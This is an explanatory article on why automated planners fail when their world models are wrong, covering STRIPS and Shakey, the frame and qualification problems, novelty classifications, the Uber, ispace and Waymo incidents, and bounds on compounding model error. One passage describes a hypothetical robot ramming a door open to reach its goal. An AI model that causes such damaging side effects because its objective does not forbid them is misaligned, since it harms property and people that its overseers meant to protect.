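# Why planned autonomy fails when the world differs from the model, and whether learning can repair it

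## What does a planner assume about the world?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence about working out a course of action before taking it. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of actions a machine can take, and a goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search happens inside the computer, so the planner needs a world model, which is any description, written by hand or learned from data, that a system uses to predict the results of its actions. A plan that works in the model may not work in the real world.

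A *state* describes the world at one moment as a list of facts ("the robot is in room 1", "the door is open"). An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the machine can take it, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* lists the facts that should hold at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. When a person writes down the facts and actions by hand, the result is a *domain model*, usually in PDDL, the language that *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) calls the de facto standard for planning problems.

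Shakey was the first robot to work this way. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed it between 1966 and 1972, and the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with touch sensors, a range-finder and a television camera that shook whenever the cart moved. It rolled from room to room and pushed large boxes, following plans from a program called STRIPS. The team also adapted the robot's surroundings to suit it. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reports that they painted the boxes plain red, grey or white, arranged the lighting to leave almost no shadows, and chose floor tile without detectable markings. Even so, the program that checked the path for obstacles picked up texture in the tiles at steep camera angles and raised false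 alarms.

### The formal version

Bercher and colleagues set out the simplest formalism, classical planning. A domain model is a pair D = (F, A), where F is a finite set of facts and A a finite set of actions. A state s is any subset of F. The facts in s are true and every other fact in F is false, a convention that researchers call the closed-world assumption. Each action consists of four sets of facts,

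a = (pre⁺, pre⁻, eff⁺, eff⁻),

which hold, in order, the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts that must be false beforehand, the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false. The action applies in s if pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅. Taking it leads to the successor state

s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false from the state, then adds the facts it makes true. A planning problem also includes an initial state s₀ and a goal g ⊆ F. A plan is a sequence a₁, …, aₙ in which a₁ applies in s₀, each later action applies in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state contains g.

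The formula for s′ implicitly makes a strong assumption that an action changes only what it lists. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted this assumption in *STRIPS*, the technical note that first described the planner, to avoid a practical difficulty with an earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green. That system planned by proving theorems, and it needed an explicit axiom for everything an action did not affect, such as that objects stay put when the robot moves. After each imagined step, the program might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. Listing only the changes avoided that work. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson listed further assumptions in their planner: only one action could occur at a time, nothing changed except through the planned actions, and actions took effectively no time. They thought that early progress had perhaps needed such severe simplifications.

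Under the closed-world assumption, a state cannot represent a fact as unknown. If "the door is locked" is a fact in F and the state does not contain it, the planner treats the door as unlocked, even if nobody has checked. Shakey's model could represent incomplete knowledge. It consisted of statements in predicate logic, and one of Nilsson's examples states that a certain box is in one of two rooms. Each room also had a grid marking the floor that the robot had not yet explored.

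### A box, two rooms and a door

A robot stands in room 1 and has to bring a box there from room 2. Door D1 connects the rooms, and the robot's model lists D1 as open. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, used much the same errand to introduce their planner. Here is their "go through door" action, with this door and these rooms filled in:

| Go through D1 from room 1 into room 2 | |
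|---|---|
| Preconditions | D1 is a door; D1 is open; room 2 is a room; the robot is next to D1; the robot is in room 1; D1 connects room 1 with room 2 |
| Effects, made false | the robot is in room 1; the robot is next to D1; the robot is at its old coordinates |
| Effects, made true | the robot is in room 2 |

The planner works backwards from the goal. "The box is in room 1" is not among the initial facts, so STRIPS looks for an action with that effect and finds "push box through door". The preconditions of this action are that the door is open, the box is next to the door and the robot is next to the box. Each precondition that does not yet hold becomes a smaller goal, and the search repeats until it reaches actions that apply in the initial state. With the 1972 actions, the resulting plan has five steps, in which the robot goes to the door, goes through it, goes to the box, pushes the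 box to the door and pushes it through. Such searches were slow on the machines of the time. The first published version of STRIPS took 123 seconds to plan a five-step trip to a spot in another room.

Two of the five steps need the door to be open. No action in the plan closes it, so the planner assumes it is open both times. The model doesn't include draughts, so if one closes the door while the robot is in room 2, the prediction for the last step will be wrong.

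Even the condition that the door be open was added later. In the action table published a year earlier in *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), the robot could go through any door it stood next to, provided it was in the right room and on the floor (in that version it could also climb on boxes). The 1972 table adds the open-door condition and drops the floor condition. Each list covers what its authors expected to vary in the tasks at hand, which is how people generally write preconditions.

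### Three faults

Suppose first that the door is shut but the state contains "D1 is open". The description of the action is correct, because it requires an open door and the robot is stuck without one. The error is in the robot's belief about the current state, so it needs to correct that entry and plan again, perhaps using another door. Shakey's software had a command, REPLACE, for swapping one fact for another, and Nilsson mentions using it to record that a previously closed door is now open. Fikes and colleagues report an experiment in which Shakey had this kind of false belief. On its way through a second room to a third, it found a box blocking the door and went through a fourth room instead.

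Now suppose the door is open, but the building's managers have put a barrier in the doorway that lifts only for someone with a badge. Every fact in the state is correct, but the robot still cannot get through, because its model of the action leaves out the need for a badge. Looking around again does not help, because F contains no fact about badges to check. Replanning from the observed state produces the same plan and sends the robot back to the barrier. A person or program has to add a new fact and a new precondition to the domain model, and probably a new action for fetching a badge. A lasting change in the world that the system's model does not describe is called a novelty.

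In 1972, Fikes and colleagues considered an action that consistently fails to produce one of its expected effects. They suggested three remedies: delete that effect from the action's description, restrict the preconditions to the cases in which the action does produce it, or reprogram the robot so that the action works as described. For the barrier, restricting the preconditions is right. Deleting "the robot is in room 2" from the effects would leave an action that no plan could use to reach room 2, even after someone handed the robot a badge. But the failure alone does not show which remedy to choose, and the paper offers no algorithm for any of them. Fikes and colleagues also remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, not simulated ones. Even a careful author of a model cannot prevent it by listing every condition in advance, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

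In practice it can be hard to tell a wrong belief from a wrong action model. Whether a shut door or a barrier stops the robot, it has set off for room 2 and is still in room 1. Shakey's blocked doorway is also ambiguous. The 1972 action table doesn't require the doorway to be clear, so one could blame the action model as easily as the belief about where the box was.

The remaining fault is a wrong objective (the goal or reward function that the system is given to pursue). Suppose the model's facts and actions are all correct. The door is shut, as the model says, and the robot has an extra action, ramming the door, which makes "D1 is open" true and "D1 is intact" false. The robot rams the door and fetches the box. This is a correct solution by the definition of a plan, because the goal is {the box is in room 1} and Bercher and colleagues count every state that contains the goal facts as a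 goal state, whatever else it contains. If the model also includes an ordinary way of opening the door, a plan that uses it is no more correct under this definition. The broken door is a side effect, a change that the robot causes and that its objective neither requires nor rules out. A designer can add "D1 is intact" to the goal, but then also has to consider other things the robot could damage, such as the door frame, the floor and the contents of the box.

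This fault is hard to detect because, after the ramming, every fact the robot predicted matches the outcome. A shut door or a barrier, by contrast, leaves the robot somewhere other than where its model placed it. Shakey had an execution monitor, a program that checked the results of each step against the plan, but it was designed to ignore anything the goal did not depend on. Nilsson gives the example of a plan for turning off a light that also happens to leave the robot pointing in a certain direction. If the robot ends up pointing elsewhere, the monitor does not count the run as a failure. Ignoring the robot's heading is sensible, but under the same rule the monitor would also ignore a broken door.

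### Probabilities and rewards

Real actions do not always have the same result, and Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, extend the classical model of states and transitions with probabilities. The standard form is the Markov decision process. Instead of one successor state, each action a in a state s has a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ that might follow. Going through the door might work 95 times in 100 and leave the robot in room 1 the other five. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.) Instead of a goal there is a reward R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later: with γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of the same reward now. And because nobody can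 be sure which state will come next, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The three faults correspond to errors in s, P and R. The shut door is a mistake about s. The barrier is a mistake in P, since the true chance of getting through without a badge is zero. Ramming the door results from an R that includes a reward for the box but no penalty for the damage.

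Often nobody can write down P in advance. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from the rewards it receives, using either a model-based or a model-free method. A model-based learner estimates P and R from experience, or starts from estimates its designer supplies, and plans with them. A model-free learner works by trial and error without estimating P or R. It adjusts either its policy or its values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each state.

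Once the barrier goes up, a model-based learner can revise its estimate for the one transition through D1, and planning then updates the value of every state from which the door used to be the best way. A model-free learner stores separate values for all those states, and they typically fall only as the robot tries the door and fails. But it also has no planner that could search a faulty model and find routes that don't exist in the world.

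## What do hand-written models leave out, and what has it cost?

The barrier in the doorway revealed one missing precondition, which an engineer who knew about the badge could add in an hour. But going through D1 also requires that the floor behind it is still in place, the box is narrower than the door frame, nobody is standing in the way, and the robot's battery will last to the other side. There are too many such conditions for anyone to write them all down.

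### What a list of preconditions and effects misses

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, identified this difficulty, the qualification problem, in 1977. His standard example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. More conditions can be added until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody can still think of another. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving a listener the old puzzle of getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. The listener asks why they don't walk half a mile to a bridge, and suggests a helicopter when told there is no bridge. After hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

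McCarthy thought it would be cheating to rule out each of these in the statement of the puzzle, since people solve it without any such list. He proposed a different kind of rule, which he called circumscription: a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and nothing prevents it unless the known facts imply that something does. The conclusion that the boat can cross is provisional and is withdrawn if we learn that the boat leaks, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy also warned that assuming there are no other obstacles is a conjecture when the river is real, and is safe only in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies.

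A STRIPS-style planner makes the same conjecture about every action, because it treats any condition missing from pre⁺ and pre⁻ as irrelevant. Any machine needs some assumption of this kind to act, but it is difficult to withdraw the assumption when it turns out to be false.

Probabilities partly avoid the need to list every obstacle. If going through D1 succeeds 95 times in 100, the five failures can account for all the obstacles that nobody wrote down. McCarthy was sceptical of this too. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, and that they cannot give a probability to a possibility they have not considered. A single success rate avoids that objection, but it is reliable only while the unlisted obstacles occur as often as before. Once the barrier is up, the 95 per cent figure is wrong and does not show what changed.

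In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying which facts an action leaves unchanged. Green's theorem-proving planner had this problem because it needed an axiom even for the fact that opening D1 does not move the box. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, such a program could need close to 100,000 axioms, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. STRIPS avoids these axioms by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed as its effects, which works only if the lists are complete.

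Hand-written models rarely list all of an action's effects, because some effects are indirect. Accounting for these is called the ramification problem. Pushing a box through door D1 also moves whatever is in the box, and opening D1 may let in a draught that slams a door across the room. The modeller cannot simply add such effects to a fixed list, since they depend on what the box contains and which windows are open. But leaving them out produces false predictions, because the STRIPS rule assumes that anything not listed as changed stays the same. If the robot pushes a box with a book in it from room 2 to room 1, in the model the book is still in room 2.

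### How the world can change

Even a model that was adequate when it was written can become wrong later. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019), Pat Langley, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research non-profit, tried to classify the ways this happens. Langley describes any environment by its space, structures, processes and constraints, any of which can change. For example, an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water might, in a new region, meet kelp that fouls its propellers, currents that drag it off course and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

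His paper draws on a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2019 under the name SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme's first description identified nine kinds of novelty, which Langley matched to his own scheme:

| Part of the environment | Examples of change | SAIL-ON's kinds of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Space: its extent, and quantities that vary across it | A current reverses; water becomes thicker in some places than in others | Environment |
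| Structures: objects and their categories, and what agents perceive and believe | A new type of vehicle or species appears; an agent changes its belief about who is an ally | Object classes, object attributes, representations |
| Processes: how things move and react, and what actions and sensors do | Hailstorms begin; the vehicle turns more slowly; a sensor develops a blind spot | Interactions, capabilities |
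| Constraints: physical laws, and the goals and norms of agents | A reaction needs a higher temperature; the rules of a race change | Relations, goals, context |

One change can fall into several rows. The barrier and the badge are new classes of object, but the condition that the barrier lifts only for a badge is a constraint. The programme's own researchers later revised the list, and *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

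*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of novelty at each level, using a simulated fighter jet that attacks an ammunition store. If a missile site defending the store has a longer range than expected, the novelty is about an agent. If the site starts to move, the novelty is about actions, and if its orders change from guarding the store to destroying the jet, it is about goals. The jet's software plans its route around the range it expects the missiles to have, so if the range grows, a route that looks safe in the model passes within reach of them.

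These papers do not settle how hard each kind of change is to handle. Langley used a tentative ranking of the nine kinds by difficulty to hypothesize that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to interactions and capabilities. He also expected a change affecting the whole environment to do more damage than a local one but to be quicker to learn about, because it produces more evidence. Chadwick and colleagues caution that difficulty does not necessarily rise with the level. Classifications like these help researchers build tests, since a simulator can introduce changes of every kind in turn. They are less useful to someone writing a domain model, who may know that constraints can change and still not think of a specific one, such as a constraint involving badges.

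When DARPA (2019) launched SAIL-ON, the agency's Ted Senator said that when the world changes, a system should recognise the change, characterise it, adapt its response and then update its model of the world. Three failures of deployed machines show how far practice has been from that. The machines were much more elaborate than Shakey, but in each case an assumption that people had built into the design proved wrong, and people, not the machine, corrected it afterwards.

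### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her from then on but never correctly predicted her path.

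To predict an object's path, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then combined the typical goal of that class with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already found it. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the tracking history and used only the goal of the new class. An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

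That night, the software classified the woman first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, but each time the software changed her class, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It could assign a newly classified bicyclist in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane, regardless of how the person had just been moving.

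The assumption that failed most directly in Tempe was that an object's class is stable enough for the software to discard the object's history when the class changes. Many people took a simpler explanation from a factual report that the NTSB released a few weeks before its final conclusions. Fortune (2019) quoted its finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did lack an explicit goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But according to the final report, it could still predict from a person's observed speed and direction that they would cross, if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not list pedestrian among the classes the software assigned to the woman in Tempe.

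A pedestrian at that spot was foreseeable. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with signs forbidding people to cross. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after the first detection. The car had travelled over 75 metres in that time. Full braking could no longer have stopped it in time, but could have reduced the speed of the impact. However, whenever an emergency called for hard braking, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the software then found that it could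 not avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

The fallback was therefore the human operator, but the car did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Uber's engineers had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off while their system was driving.

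The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and criticised the company for not managing a foreseeable limitation of a system still under development. Faulty predictions were to be expected in testing, so the company needed other safeguards that worked. It had instead weakened the ones it had, for example by cutting the crew from two operators to one.

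Afterwards Uber's engineers changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when its class changes. The company left Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Tempe altered the surroundings, much as SRI had done for Shakey, by replacing the brick pattern with rocks that are hard to walk on and adding more signs.

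### The Moon, 2023

A lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace discarded correct measurements of its altitude, much as the software in Tempe discarded its own record of where a person had been. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023, Japan time. According to ispace (2023), it completed the planned deceleration and was upright and moving at less than one metre per second, as it should have been just above the ground. But it was still about five kilometres up when its software put its altitude at zero. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

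The error began when the lander flew over a crater rim, a cliff about three kilometres high, and its measured altitude jumped. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and notes that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly. But the software filtered out readings that differed too much from its own running estimate of the altitude, so it classed the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

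A filter of this kind compares a measured altitude z with an estimated altitude ẑ and rejects the measurement if |z − ẑ| exceeds a threshold. ispace included it to protect the lander from a broken sensor, but it works only if the estimate is right when the two differ widely. Over the crater rim the estimate was wrong, and the filter rejected readings from the rangefinder, the instrument that could have corrected it. The estimate therefore stayed wrong, and the filter would have rejected later correct readings too.

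The lander's software detected a mismatch between the world and its expectations, the first of the steps Senator listed, but failed at the second by attributing the mismatch to the wrong cause. Its fallback was to continue on the estimate alone. A lander on a powered descent has limited fuel, so it cannot wait for a person to look at the problem, as a stopped car can.

If the lander had trusted its own estimate less, it would have risked reacting to harmless variation in its sensor readings. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose developers had tested it in a simulator where every change in a sensor reading meant a real change in the world. Readings in the sea vary for many reasons, so software that assumes this constantly reports discrepancies and can get stuck making new plans, and the robot may then freeze or drift off course. The developers had to group similar readings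 together before the robot could operate in open water. The right threshold for reacting to a discrepancy depends on how often sensors fail and how rough the terrain is, and a designer has to estimate both beforehand.

ispace traced its own misjudgement to a change of plan. It had chosen a different landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, the stage at which a spacecraft's detailed design is normally settled. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. So the filter had a weakness from the start, and the change of site put a three-kilometre cliff in the way. The repair again fell to the engineers. ispace announced that it would revise the software and simulate a wider range of landings for its next two missions, too late for the lander on the Moon.

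### San Francisco, 2025

Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some stopped and blocked streets across the city.

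Waymo's world model covered the power cut, but the company misjudged what would happen when cars asked for help. At some dark signals, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer. In its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) says the answer usually comes promptly. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions.

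Such a system can fail quickly. In an invented example, ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, delays stay short. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, the last of them for another ten minutes. Requests rarely bunch together on an ordinary day because the cars have unrelated problems, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem within a few hours. In planning terms, asking for confirmation is an action with a quick answer as its expected effect and an unlisted precondition that not too many other cars are asking.

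The cars were designed to wait, so waiting would not have registered as a fault, and people at Waymo had to recognise the problem. They suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, nearly an hour after the surge began, and started parking the cars or recalling them to depots. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account, but the software and its management are hard to separate, because the rule that a car must wait for an answer is part of its software and was safe only if the company could answer.

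Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car that can't handle a situation. It causes more disruption when many cars do it at once, and Waymo and the city differ on how much it caused. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was classed as unable to continue without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. It also reported at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car in person.

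Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative conceded at a regulator's conference in January 2026 that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances." According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A third was in the way when firefighters reached the substation where the blackout had started. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

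The agency could identify 42 separate incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent things to do than record incidents. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. During an earlier emergency that June, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response.

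Waymo's staff made the repairs. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and it acknowledged that they needed adjusting for its present fleet size. It added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so that they ask less often. The marking works like a new fact in a domain model. It deals with blackouts, but another kind of event that confuses hundreds of cars at once could still create a queue. The city therefore asked for broader emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rulemaking. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but would not disclose how many cars it has for each remote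 worker, a number needed to judge whether the backlog could happen again.

### Further trouble in 2026

The next large disruption in San Francisco came during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, an event whose date and place were known in advance. More than 100,000 people filled the waterfront. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage where they drove. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic, so a few removals took three to four hours. These accounts attribute the problems to crowds and congestion, not a shortage of remote workers. The mayor asked the state to require companies to show in tests that their cars can cope with large public events, and to adapt their routes and service during emergencies.

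Waymo's handling of floods has been harder to fix with a software update. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company changed the software, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, cars instead stopped at or in the water and blocked junctions. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steered around it. Waymo paused its service in the city until the weather improved.

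A day earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling the situation an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo responded by withdrawing its cars from freeways in all its markets. Construction zones are common, but their lanes and barriers move from one day to the next.

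## How does a small error in the model ruin a long plan?

Most of the failures described so far each came from one large mistake, such as the filter that rejected correct altitudes over the Moon. A slightly wrong model can also ruin a plan if the plan is long enough. Suppose each step works with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the plan. The plan's chance of success is then 0.99 raised to the number of steps. The five-step errand with the box succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, a 50-step plan about 60 per cent, and a 100-step plan about 37 per cent. For a 50-step plan to work nine times in ten, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

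Real steps are rarely independent. The errand takes the robot through D1 twice, and a door that is open on the way out is probably still open on the way back, so the plan is more likely to succeed than multiplying the steps' probabilities would suggest. The robot can also retry some failed steps.

Prediction errors build up over a long plan. To predict 50 steps ahead, a model predicts the result of the first step, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on. If the first prediction puts the robot ten centimetres too far to the left, the model predicts the second step from the wrong position. Researchers call this buildup compounding error.

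### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, bounds how far such errors can distort a policy's value, the expected sum of its discounted rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the version below.

The real world has transition probabilities P and rewards R, and the model has slightly different ones, P̂ and R̂. Both have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The robot follows the same policy in both, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that this policy takes it from s to s′. The model's largest error in the expected reward is ε_R. Its transition error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities over all possible next states (the L1 distance), and ε_T is the largest such error in any state.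 If going through D1 really works 95 per cent of the time and the model has 95.5 per cent, the modelled probability is 0.005 too high for success and 0.005 too low for failure, so the total error is 0.01.

The lemma states that for every state s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's value in the real world and V̂ its value in the model.

To derive it, start from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state, V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s)V(s′). The same holds in the model, with hats on everything. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s)V(s′), gives

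V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)]V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The reward difference is at most ε_R. In the middle term, every V(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint 1/(2(1 − γ)) from every value leaves the sum unchanged, and no value is then further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero. The middle term is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). If Δ is the largest value error in any state, the last term is at most γΔ. Together,

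Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, for a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. Suppose the model has the rewards exactly right and ε_T is 0.01, as with the door. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, so an error of half a percentage point per step could make the estimated value wrong by nearly half the scale. With γ = 0.9, the same error gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale of 10, or 4.5 per cent. The bound shrinks this much because of the square in its second term. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in the value can grow with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of errors in the reward grows only in proportion to the horizon.

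A planner can lose more than the value error, because it picks the policy that is best in the model, and the model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of a better one. Lobel and Parr show that the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most twice the value error.

### Why the usual loss is smaller

The lemma describes the worst case, and it overstates even that. Its derivation allows a fresh error of ε_T at every step, including in the share of probability that has already gone wrong, and after enough steps this adds up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the world still have in common. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which leads to the bound

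1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

In the example, the bound is about 33 instead of 49.5. No smaller bound is possible, because one case reaches it. In that case, the real robot stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of dropping into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The starting state is therefore worth 100 in the real world and about 67 in the model, a difference of about 33.

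Few real errors are certain to ruin a plan. A robot that ends up in the wrong part of a corridor can go back, and an error in one direction may cancel an earlier one. Many errors don't affect the task at all. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a simulated grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added random noise to a perfect model, either to facts that mattered, such as the positions of the agent and the key, or to facts that didn't, such as the position of a distracting object. They compared two of the resulting models whose total prediction errors were within 1 per cent of each other. The planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of trials when the noise was in the irrelevant facts, as often as with the perfect model, but in only 37 per cent when it was in the important ones. Noise in the important positions did little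 harm when it was small enough for the planner to round them to the right cell.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. Wang and colleagues knew which facts mattered because they had built the grid. They reported a negative result when they tried to estimate which facts mattered from a learned model, as a developer would have to in practice.

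A model that predicts more accurately one step ahead can still be worse for long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a world model on a simulated task with two rooms. The version that was most accurate one step ahead was the worst at reaching distant goals, though three versions are too few to establish the reason. On the same task, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the planner's success rate fell from 94 per cent for nearby goals to 26 per cent for goals four times as far away. When he replaced the rule for scoring plans with one that estimated how reachable the goal was, the success rate was 98 per cent at both distances. So compounding error is not necessarily the reason a planner fails at long tasks. But the new rule also needed fairly accurate predictions. With a less accurate model, its success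 rate was only 34 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler rule.

### Shorter plans

Frequent replanning limits how long errors can build up. A robot that plans five steps, takes one, looks around and plans again never relies on a prediction more than five steps ahead. For a plan with a fixed number of steps H, no discounting and exact rewards, the lemma's bound is ε_T × H(H − 1)/4. With ε_T = 0.01, a prediction of total reward could be wrong by up to about 6.1 out of a possible 50 (12 per cent) over 50 steps, but by at most 0.05 out of 5 (1 per cent) over five steps.

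*HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner of this kind, which replans from a real observation at every step. On four simulated control tasks, it did best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of its usual six made its results 9 to 86 per cent worse on three of the tasks, and planning took three to five times as long.

A short horizon can also leave out the benefit of an action. A robot that needs a badge from a distant office to get through a door must first move away from the door, and a five-step plan may end before that move helps. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, once with a learned model and once with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Even with the simulator, planning failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined sequence.

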